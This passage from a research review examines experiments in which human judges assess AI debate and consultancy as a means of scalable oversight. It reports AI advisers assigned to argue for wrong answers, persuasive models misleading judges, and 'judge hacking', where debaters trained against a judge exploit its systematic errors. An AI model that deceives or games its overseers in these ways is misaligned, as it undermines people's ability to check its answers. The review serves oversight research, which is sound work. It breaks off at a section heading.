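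Some of the resulting advice would help judges in any experiment of this kind. Judges learned to present a consultant with the best case for the other answer, so that the consultant had to find evidence against it and might be caught in a lie. They also learned to ask for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Other tips worked only against GPT-4. When asked to summarise the whole story, GPT-4 sometimes gave away the correct answer while it was supposed to be arguing for the wrong one, a mistake that a better liar would not make.

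Practice can therefore raise accuracy without improving judging skill. After dozens of sessions, a judge may have learned how 18 colleagues argue and how QuALITY's question writers think. Knowing how the writers think was useful because the task was to pick the answer the writer had marked as correct. The experiment had no group of unpractised judges, so nobody can say how many of the 84 points came from practice. The feedback depended on an answer key, as it had in the single-turn experiment.

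In 2026, Carro and colleagues instead had each of their 507 participants judge only once, partly so that one debate could not influence the next. The judges read a finished debate of three turns per side and could not question the debaters. This design measures how debate affects first-time judges and avoids clustering by judge. Their judges were much less accurate after a debate than those in New York, but the topics, the debaters and the judges' starting beliefs also differed. Measuring the effect of practice would require giving the same debates to new and experienced judges.

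### What the wrong verdicts revealed

With so few sessions, the team could read every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and label the causes. The published percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. These were the main causes, and a session could have more than one.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side did not use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
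| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| The liar appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge | 7 | 6 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 5 | 0 |
| The judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 3 | 1 |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 | 1 |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

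This separates judges' errors from debaters' errors, which an accuracy figure cannot do. It also suggests easy remedies. In eight debates, the judge stopped either after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the reasoning behind the verdict. For example, a rule could require one more round in these situations. If this had led all eight judges to the right answer, accuracy would have been about 90 per cent, though some of them would surely still have been wrong.

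In consultancies, more than half of the wrong verdicts involved evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest adviser. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues expected this problem to worsen as advisers become more skilled, but expected the most common fault in debates, an honest debater's poor use of evidence, to become rarer.

That prediction is weakened by the fact that better debaters also lie better. The team labelled only wrong verdicts, so the analysis covers arguments that honest debaters missed but not those that losing liars missed. Some of the 130 correct verdicts may have depended on a liar overlooking a good argument. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this problem and explained that it is hard to fix because someone would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. The researchers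 also assigned the labels knowing the outcome of each debate when they read its transcript.

Obfuscated arguments, which OpenAI's team had been unable to overcome, did not noticeably harm the debates. This may be because a dispute about a short story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can quote, while the physics puzzles needed long chains of reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence that obfuscation would be rare in technical subjects.

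### How firm is the ten-point advantage?

Judges were right in 130 of the 154 human debates and 71 of the 96 human consultancies. A standard test of the difference gives p = 0.04, as Michael and colleagues reported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 21 percentage points. The result is fragile, because one more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised p to 0.06.

The experiment was also small. If debate raises accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent, 154 debates and 96 consultancies would detect the difference only about half of the time. The observed advantage had to be at least about 10 points to be statistically significant, so the published figure may well be too high.

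The test treats all sessions as independent, but Michael and colleagues said they were not. Judges served repeatedly, the team drew several questions from each story, and some questions had more than one debate. The 154 debates covered only about 107 questions from 54 stories. A design effect of just 1.07 would raise p above 0.05, and one of 1.5 would raise it to about 0.10, with an interval from −2 to 23 points.

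In the first of two checks, the team compared the variance of all verdicts with the variance among verdicts on the same question or story. If the choice of question largely decided the outcome, verdicts on the same question would mostly agree and vary less. There was no sign of this in human debates, where the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 both within questions and within stories. But most questions had only one debate, so there were few repeats from which to measure agreement.

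The other check was a model that allowed judges to differ in skill and in how well they did under each condition. Debate still had an advantage (p = 0.0487), which better addresses the concern that the debates had better judges. However, the model did not account for differences between stories, questions or debaters, and a few outstanding debaters could have affected many sessions.

Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for the timing of the conditions. The team developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023 and added the AI debaters in July, after four months of collecting human debates. The participants also changed as people's availability did. When consultancies began, many judges had practised on debates but not on consultancies, which would favour debate. But they also knew the stories' style and had learned to question a liar, which would help in a consultancy. Starting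 all four conditions in the same week and assigning sessions at random would have avoided the problem, but the team had not yet thought of two of the conditions when it began collecting data.

Six of the seven authors also debated and judged, and every judge could tell which format they were in. These authors had some interest in debate doing well, although their scores depended on being right in both formats.

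These doubts concern only debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges clearly learned something from debates, since they began close to 50 per cent and finished at 84 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points even at a design effect of 1.5. A later experiment with AI debaters is also reassuring. Julian Michael recounted in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it too found debate ahead of consultancy with human judges, though he listed the use of a single kind of task as a caveat.

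Michael and colleagues also suggest that debate improves with the debaters' skill while consultancy deteriorates, but the evidence for this is thinner. When humans replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debates and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancies. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and a test of whether the two formats moved in different directions gives p of about 0.13, even assuming all the sessions were independent.

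GPT-4 also differed from the humans in more than general skill. It quoted less than half as much per round and often repeated itself. Judges were right more often when it lied (87 per cent) than when it told the truth (74 per cent), apparently because its lies were so clumsy that catching one settled the question.

### Non-coders judging code

The New York group next tried to replace hidden text with a real gap in ability. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged arguments about code. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and judges could also search the web.

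The team hired five judges who had already worked on another debate experiment. In each pilot they judged ten debates and ten consultancies, all on the same four questions. The first pilot used easy programming problems and GPT-4 Turbo. Judges were right in eight of the ten debates and in all ten consultancies. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus. Judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

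Ten sessions per condition on four questions are too few to show that consultancy is better than debate, and the postmortem does not treat the pilots as a negative result for debate. The team was worried that consultancy worked so well, because if a dishonest adviser can't fool someone who knows nothing about programming, the experiment hasn't recreated the danger that debate is meant to address.

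The transcripts showed why the advisers failed. In one case, a function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the function's analysis was metaphorical, and the judge didn't believe it. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt mentioned misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to defending the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest debater then made mistakes too. Giving the dishonest model a falsified record of the program's steps had little effect.

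Judges hardly used the search box, and when they did, some searched for a variable name, which means nothing outside its program. This was a serious weakness in the design because a skilled liar could invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works, which a judge could expose only by checking outside sources. A reader of the postmortem suggested that judges could have asked both models what to look up.

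The team dropped the project in that form after 40 sessions. They concluded in their postmortem that such experiments need models that can mislead a judge persuasively throughout a conversation, perhaps models trained to do so.

### Are human debaters still a good stand-in?

In 2023 it made sense to hire a university debate team, because the experiment was meant to predict how debate would work with very capable AI, and people argued better than GPT-4 did. That reason has weakened. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat in which an AI or a person argued for it.

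The human side included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Training did little to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

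The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims was closely correlated with the change in opinion.

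The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was also nearly unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody contradicted the persuader. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 per cent of the time in 2023, and these conversations suggest that a current AI could do so more often. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a judge gives a verdict at the end of the session, before the effect could fade.

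The result may not apply directly to debate, for two reasons. First, policy proposals have no answer key, and arguing for one side of a political question is easier than defending a false answer about a story against someone who can quote it. The failed code pilots showed how badly a persuasive model can defend false answers, although they used much older models. Second, a debate opponent can point out false claims, provided there is room to answer them.

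That makes the length limit more important than it looked in 2023. The limit of 750 characters per turn is about 130 words, which is more than the elite debaters usually wrote but less than half of what the unrestricted AI wrote. Skilled people may still be a reasonable substitute for AI debaters under such a limit. Without one, a dishonest AI could make more claims in a turn than an honest opponent could answer or a judge could check, and experiments with human debaters could not measure how that affects accuracy.

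The New York group had already begun to train models to win debates and to have other models judge them, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). But Michael argued in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models were still poor at both debating and judging, and that making debate work would probably take human feedback on the scale that developers already collect for ordinary training.

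## What the judge already knows or believes

The New York judges began almost every debate with no idea of the answer, because they had not read the story. On a question about law, medicine or a pandemic, judges already have some knowledge and often an opinion, so an experimenter has to decide how much domain expertise the judges should have and find out what they believe before the session starts.

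Judges who already know the answer raise the final accuracy but reduce the measured effect of the protocol. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent among people who don't know the answer. If 40 per cent of the judges already know it and are right either way, measured accuracy rises from 76 to 88 per cent, a gain of 12 points instead of 20.

Judges who know too little cause a different problem, because judging skill doesn't help much if they can't follow the terms of an argument. In the New York code pilots, some non-programmers searched the web for a variable name because they didn't know what was worth looking up. A participant in *Confirmation bias* struggled to understand a legal question and reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The best judge for these experiments understands each step but could not have worked out the answer alone. OpenAI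 tried to select such people with a screening test that required good critical reasoning and at least one mistake in easy physics.

### People and a model together

Bowman and colleagues ran one of the first experiments with judges chosen because they lacked relevant knowledge. Ten people, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, chatted with an unreliable AI assistant and then answered multiple-choice questions. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other five had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story it was about. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

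Bowman and colleagues wanted the person and the model together to do better than either alone. If the pair beats only the person, the person should have accepted the model's answers, and if it beats only the model, the person didn't need help. The pairs met this standard on both tasks, as these accuracies (in per cent) show.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
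| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method tested | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |

The human averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out the exam participant who outscored the model without its help, and a speed-reader who scored 89 per cent on the reading questions, compared with 49 per cent for the other four. They acknowledged that these exclusions made it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

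With the model's help, people's average confidence on exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, overtaking their accuracy. On reading questions it rose from 38 to 75 per cent, close to their accuracy of 77 per cent. Participants in the reading task could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, while those answering exam questions had to rely on its statements and what they already knew.

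### Knowledge the model lacked

Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning contributed to the gain, since participants described cross-examining the assistant and asking for facts before opinions. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues checked this against the transcripts. In 399 conversations about exam questions, people whose final answer was right sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, while those whose final answer was wrong sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the reading task.

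Recchia and colleagues suggested that participants had answered the questions they knew and followed the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. With four options per question, someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the others scores about 57 per cent, as the participants did alone. If that person instead follows the model on the unknown questions, and the model is right on 57 per cent of those, the score is

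0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

The participants scored 75.4 per cent with the model. The close match is partly luck, because people are not always sure what they know, and the model probably did worse on the questions they found hard. Still, the participants could have made the whole gain without finding a flaw in the model's reasoning.

The message counts are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so longer conversations would be less accurate even if every extra message helped. The analysis also treats the conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions.

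If the explanation is right, the gain will disappear as models improve, because a person who knows the answers to 43 per cent of the questions can help only on those the model gets wrong.

### Can judges do better than following the model?

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the artificial language Lojban. In both experiments the model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

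In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, spending a median of about seven minutes on each. They gave a first answer, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read an argument the model had written for each answer before the conversation. In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

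| What judges had | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 69 |
| The same, plus an argument for each answer | 73 |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74 |
| The same, plus research questions from GPT-4 | 73 |
| Online research without AI (ten people) | 73 |
| *Always following the model* | *75* |

No group was more accurate than the model. In the preliminary experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent afterwards, still significantly below the model's 75 per cent. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. According to the figures in *Confirmation bias*, participants corrected 72 of these 192 errors but failed to accept about 100 of the 576 right answers. The 72 corrections overstate the participants' skill, because in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to the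 right answer. In another 40, participants drew out a contradiction or combined several replies to reach the answer.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis, it helped on the questions the model got wrong. This is the result most favourable to debate, though participants read only one argument per side, with no replies. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no clear difference.

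At $17.50 per question, the main experiment's roughly 5,100 judgements cost at least $89,000. The research questions didn't help. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received them did slightly worse (72 per cent compared with 74, p = 0.027). There was no such difference among the 39 people in the second wave, who also earned $15 for each correct answer. When domain experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers, they thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

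The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied far more than those of the two assisted groups, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. On 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points among equally able people. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the model's answer may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. This can't be established from ten people who were recruited separately from the main groups, but anyone looking for superjudges should probably test candidates before showing them the model's answers.

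Simple measures of ability or background poorly predicted who judged well. In the preliminary experiment, accuracy was weakly correlated with numeracy (0.25) and with a test of logical deduction (0.15), but not with two other reasoning tests. The true correlations may be higher, since a score based on four questions is mostly luck. In the main experiment, people who reported experience in medicine, law or artificial languages were not clearly better judges. That comparison relied on yes-or-no answers about experience, so it is weak evidence of what a practising surgeon or lawyer could do.

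### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

Participants in the main experiment gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after reading it, and after doing their research. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

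Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a judge's research finds contrary evidence against 30 per cent of wrong answers and misleading evidence against 5 per cent of right ones. A judge who starts out 75 per cent sure that the model is right should become 80 per cent sure after finding nothing, which will happen on 70 per cent of the wrong answers. A judge who does find contrary evidence should drop to 33 per cent. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should then fall from 75 to about 66 per cent.

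It rose in the experiment. Participants may have missed or discounted the contrary evidence, as the confirmation-bias explanation implies. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and online sources on those 12 may have been unusually misleading or hard to understand. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing how well people answer the same questions when they research them without first seeing the model's answer.

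Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to lay judges and the simple protocols they tested, which did not include multi-turn debate. They knew of no published test in which any protocol with human judges had beaten a frontier model that chose its own answer. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

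### How often the model should be wrong

In ordinary consultancy the adviser is wrong half the time, so 200 judgements give 100 chances to catch an error and 100 chances to reject a right answer. The experiment has equal statistical power for both. But its judges have no reason to trust the adviser, whereas people who use a good model learn that it is usually right. The design therefore can't measure the bias that this knowledge creates.

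A realistic error rate restores the bias but leaves few errors to study. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, 200 judgements include only 20 errors. If judges catch half of them, the margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for 100 errors. Showing that a protocol raises the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 per cent takes about 94 errors in each condition. At 20 minutes per judgement, each condition needs about 190 judgements (63 hours) if the model is wrong half of the time, but 940 (313 hours) if it is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

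Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well judges catch errors. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 answers right, and judges catch 8 of the 20 errors (40 per cent) but reject 9 of the right answers (5 per cent). Their accuracy is 89.5 per cent, just below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. To score higher than that with a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, judges must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right answers.

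The model's error rate can determine whether the same judges seem to help. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right about 82 per cent of the time when the model's direct answer was right, and 37.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy (per cent) | Judges' accuracy (per cent) | Gain over following the model (points) |
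|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 75 | 71 | −4 |
| 90 | 78 | −12 |

In practice the rates would change too, because judges who know that a model is right 90 per cent of the time would probably trust it more. An experimenter therefore can't collect data with a model that is right 50 per cent of the time and recalculate the result for a better one. Recchia and colleagues chose 75 per cent, a compromise that gives 50 errors in 200 judgements and still lets judges learn that the model is usually right. Whatever the error rate, a study should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

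### Judges with opposed beliefs

Judges may also start with beliefs about the subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and chose 68 judges who disagreed about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true or false in 448 consultancies and 448 debates of about 11 minutes each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advisers and debaters. Judges could question them over three rounds but could not open their sources.

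Mainstream judges and sceptics were almost equally accurate before the debates, judging 64 and 62 per cent of the claims correctly. A judge's general belief is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they think about the specific claim. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, and a person could easily get this wrong while correctly believing that masks help.

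Debate raised sceptics' accuracy from 62 to 69 per cent, about as much as it helped mainstream judges. Consultancy also raised sceptics' accuracy, from 59 to 64 per cent, but made mainstream judges less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and only 5 for sceptics, and the 5-point lead could be due to chance. A test of whether debate's lead differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

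The first answers show how judges responded to an adviser who agreed or disagreed with them.

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right at the end (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the judge | 135 | 90 |
| Wrong, and agreed with the judge | 90 | 19 |
| Right, and disagreed with the judge | 83 | 75 |
| Wrong, and disagreed with the judge | 140 | 49 |

When the adviser disagreed with them, judges changed their answer about 60 per cent of the time, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. Judges with a right answer gave it up in half of the cases where the adviser was wrong. Mainstream judges did so more often than sceptics (61 per cent compared with 39). Judges with a wrong answer were most likely to keep it when the adviser agreed with them, since nobody then gave them a reason to reconsider.

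The comparison with debate has a serious weakness, because the team ran all the consultancies first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more skilled. Accuracy before the session was similar in both phases (61 per cent for consultancy and 63 for debate), which suggests that the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But that accuracy reflects domain expertise rather than judging skill, so better judging could still explain part of debate's advantage. Assigning the same judges to both protocols in random order would have avoided the problem.

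### Recording the first answer

An experimenter can measure judges' starting accuracy by asking a separate group to answer without help, or by asking each judge before the session begins. Carro and colleagues asked each judge first to check that debate had changed minds and not merely attracted people who already knew the truth.

Recording each judge's answer before and after a session shows changes that an average hides. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, about 15 per cent of sessions ended with a wrong answer corrected, in both debate and consultancy. But judges abandoned a right answer in 23 per cent of consultancies and only 9 per cent of debates. For this group, debate's advantage came entirely from judges abandoning fewer right answers. Comparing separate groups of judges with and without help could have shown the change in accuracy but not where it came from.

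Judges should first give a probability for the exact question, before they see any argument or the model's answer. If they only chose between A and B, a change from 55 to 95 per cent sure would not show up. Recchia and colleagues analysed such changes as log-odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability the judge gives to an answer. On this scale, a move from 50 to 73 per cent is about as large as one from 95 to 98. The researchers limited probabilities to between 1 and 99 per cent, because complete certainty has infinite log-odds. Asking judges again after they see the model's answer but before they do their own research, as Recchia and colleagues did in their main experiment, shows which of the two changed the judges' minds.

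Debaters should not see the judge's first answer, because a debater who knows what the judge believes can tailor the argument to it. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but hid them from the debaters throughout the session.

Asking judges for a first answer might affect their verdict. Judges who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would make a protocol look weaker than it is. Or having to think about the question first may make them more alert to a bad argument. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. That suggests a first attempt can help, but the research didn't test the effect of having to record an answer.

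The experiments by Carro, Recchia, Rahman and their colleagues can't show whether asking judges for a first answer changes their final verdicts, because they asked for one under every protocol they compared. If asking has the same effect on accuracy in debates and consultancies, it doesn't change the difference between them, but it still changes the accuracy figure for each. Experimenters could test for an effect directly by asking a random half of the judges for a first answer and comparing the final verdicts of the two halves. Detecting a difference between 70 and 75 per cent accuracy would take about 1,250 independent judgements in each half, so short sessions with many judges would suit this test better than long sessions with a few.

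## Several judges on the same question

An experimenter who can't find better judges can put several ordinary ones on each question and take the majority verdict. Each panel gives one verdict, so 300 judgements yield only 100 verdicts from panels of three, or about 43 from panels of seven. Whether panels are worth the smaller sample depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

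### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more accurate than its members. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and that the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

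C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Each judge right (per cent) | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 7 right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 | 39 | 35 |
| 55 | 57 | 61 | 65 |
| 60 | 65 | 71 | 79 |
| 70 | 78 | 87 | 95 |
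| 80 | 90 | 97 | over 99 |

Replacing one better judge with several ordinary ones saves judging time only if the ordinary judges are already fairly good. To match one judge who is right 84 per cent of the time, as the New York judges were in human debates, an experimenter needs five independent judges at 70 per cent, about 25 at 60 per cent, or about 100 at 55 per cent. If the better judge takes an hour and the others take ten minutes each, the panel of five takes slightly less time in total than the single judge, and the panel of 25 takes about four times as long.

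### Shared errors

Judges who read the same debate read the same misleading arguments, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right on 80 of 100 questions, but a clever lie cuts this to 30 per cent on the other 20. Each judge then averages 70 per cent. A majority vote of seven judges would be right 87 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but here it is right only 80 per cent of the time, because the panel gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and most of the others wrong. Adding more judges hardly helps, because accuracy stays near 80 per cent even for very large panels. The correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same question is only about 0.19, which an experimenter could easily overlook.

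A debater trained to persuade would make the problem worse. One kind of lie might fool each judge 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, while another fools every judge on 40 per cent of questions and nobody on the rest. Both would succeed in 40 per cent of debates before a single judge, so training against one judge would not favour either. If seven judges decided by majority vote, the first would succeed in 29 per cent of debates and the second still in 40 per cent. Training against a panel would therefore favour lies that exploit errors most judges share.

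So far, the evidence that optimisation finds judges' weaknesses comes mainly from language-model judges. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task, and that a model trained directly on the judge's ratings learns to exploit this. It also reports that training with debate can reduce the problem. Full training may not be necessary, since choosing the best of ten attempts was enough to produce some "judge hacking" (winning by exploiting the judge's errors) in the experiments in *debate with self play best of n optimization*.

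Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed juries as a remedy for judges' systematic errors in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury of varied people might reduce that risk because its members would not all have the same weakness. The argument is theoretical, and it also implies that adding jurors who share the same bias would not correct the majority's error.

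Voudouris and his co-authors consider the worst case crucial, including any claim a dishonest debater could steer the debate to. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and describes a debate as a branching tree of claims in which people judge only the ends of the branches. A jury that is systematically wrong about one claim in a hundred has high average accuracy, but a liar who can steer the debate to any of 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one the jury gets wrong.

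AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. When a jury votes, beliefs that differ from person to person tend to cancel out, but a bias that most people have does not. Training may not remove such biases either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites earlier research in which even trained judges showed anchoring (giving too much weight to an initial figure), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

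### Five experiments with 507 people

In a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas on people. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten pairs of specific claims that fit the two statements. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false claim is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

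Carro and colleagues first asked participants to choose a general statement, which sorted them into those with a correct belief and those with a mistaken one. Participants then chose a specific claim and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and answered again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and randomly removed others when one belief group was too large.

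Three of the five experiments tested single judges. In the other two, people read a debate, answered alone and then joined an online discussion. In one of these, two to four people held the discussion with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. In the other, one person exchanged short messages with two language models that argued for opposite claims. Carro and colleagues produced the voting results without a separate experiment, by putting people who had read debates on the same claim into 72 groups of three and counting their individual answers, either equally or with more weight for confident judges.

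| Protocol | Number | Right before (per cent) | Right after (per cent) | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate, tested on the same claim | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| Debate, tested on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Debate in the human discussion experiment | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | .118 |
| Human discussion after that debate | the same 127 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 1.0 |
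| Debate in the mixed discussion experiment | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 1.0 |
| Mixed discussion after that debate | the same 105 | 54.3 | 57.1 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | .028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | .028 |

The sizes of the two discussion experiments can be calculated from the published percentages. With those sizes, the five experiments add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the stated total of 507. Carro and colleagues do not explain the difference.

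### How much did debate help?

In the 92-person experiment, 19 judges switched from the wrong claim to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. People in both discussion experiments followed the same debate protocol before their discussions began, so the study tested that protocol three times. Accuracy rose by 16, 11 and 4 percentage points. Across all three experiments, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48 to 59 per cent. The combined gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about 5 if the judgements are independent. This is firmer evidence that debate helped than the headline result, but the benefit is smaller.

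Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Consultancy misled 18 people and corrected 16, while raising average confidence from 57 to 73. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 24. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests), but by only 13 points (p ≈ 0.10) when all three debate groups are included.

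Average hourly pay also varied, from £10.40 in the mixed discussion and £11.48 in consultancy to about £17 to £20 in the other experiments. The two lowest-paid experiments showed the smallest changes from debate or consultancy. This may be a coincidence, and slow participants would lower the hourly figure even if everyone received the same fee. Randomly assigning participants to the protocols at the same rate of pay would show whether the differences in results remain.

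Nearly all of the overall figures depend on the mix of judges, which Carro and colleagues chose. In the 92-person experiment, debate raised accuracy from 62 to 70 per cent among people with a correct general belief and from 20 to 44 per cent among those with a mistaken one. The mistaken group did worse than a coin toss under every protocol. If four out of five judges had held the correct belief instead of about half, the same accuracies would have given an average of 65 per cent, and no version of single-judge debate comes close to a 90 per cent target.

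### Did the benefit transfer to related claims?

In one experiment, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. 58.4 per cent were right, about the same as when the test used the original claim, so Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reading the debate appeared to transfer.

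The data don't establish this. The 50.6 and 58.4 per cent come from different questions, and the second set may have been easier. Final accuracy was not significantly above 50 per cent (p of about 0.14, even before correction). The comparison with the original test doesn't establish it either, because the confidence interval runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes a large loss. A control group that answered the second question without reading any debate would have provided a baseline.

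Transfer should also have been easy, because the specific claims in a topic rest on the same general fact. Anyone convinced by the first debate that supersonic airliners existed had good reason to believe that one could crash. Yet few people were right, which suggests that many had not drawn the general conclusion or had not been convinced by the first debate.

### Why voting came out ahead

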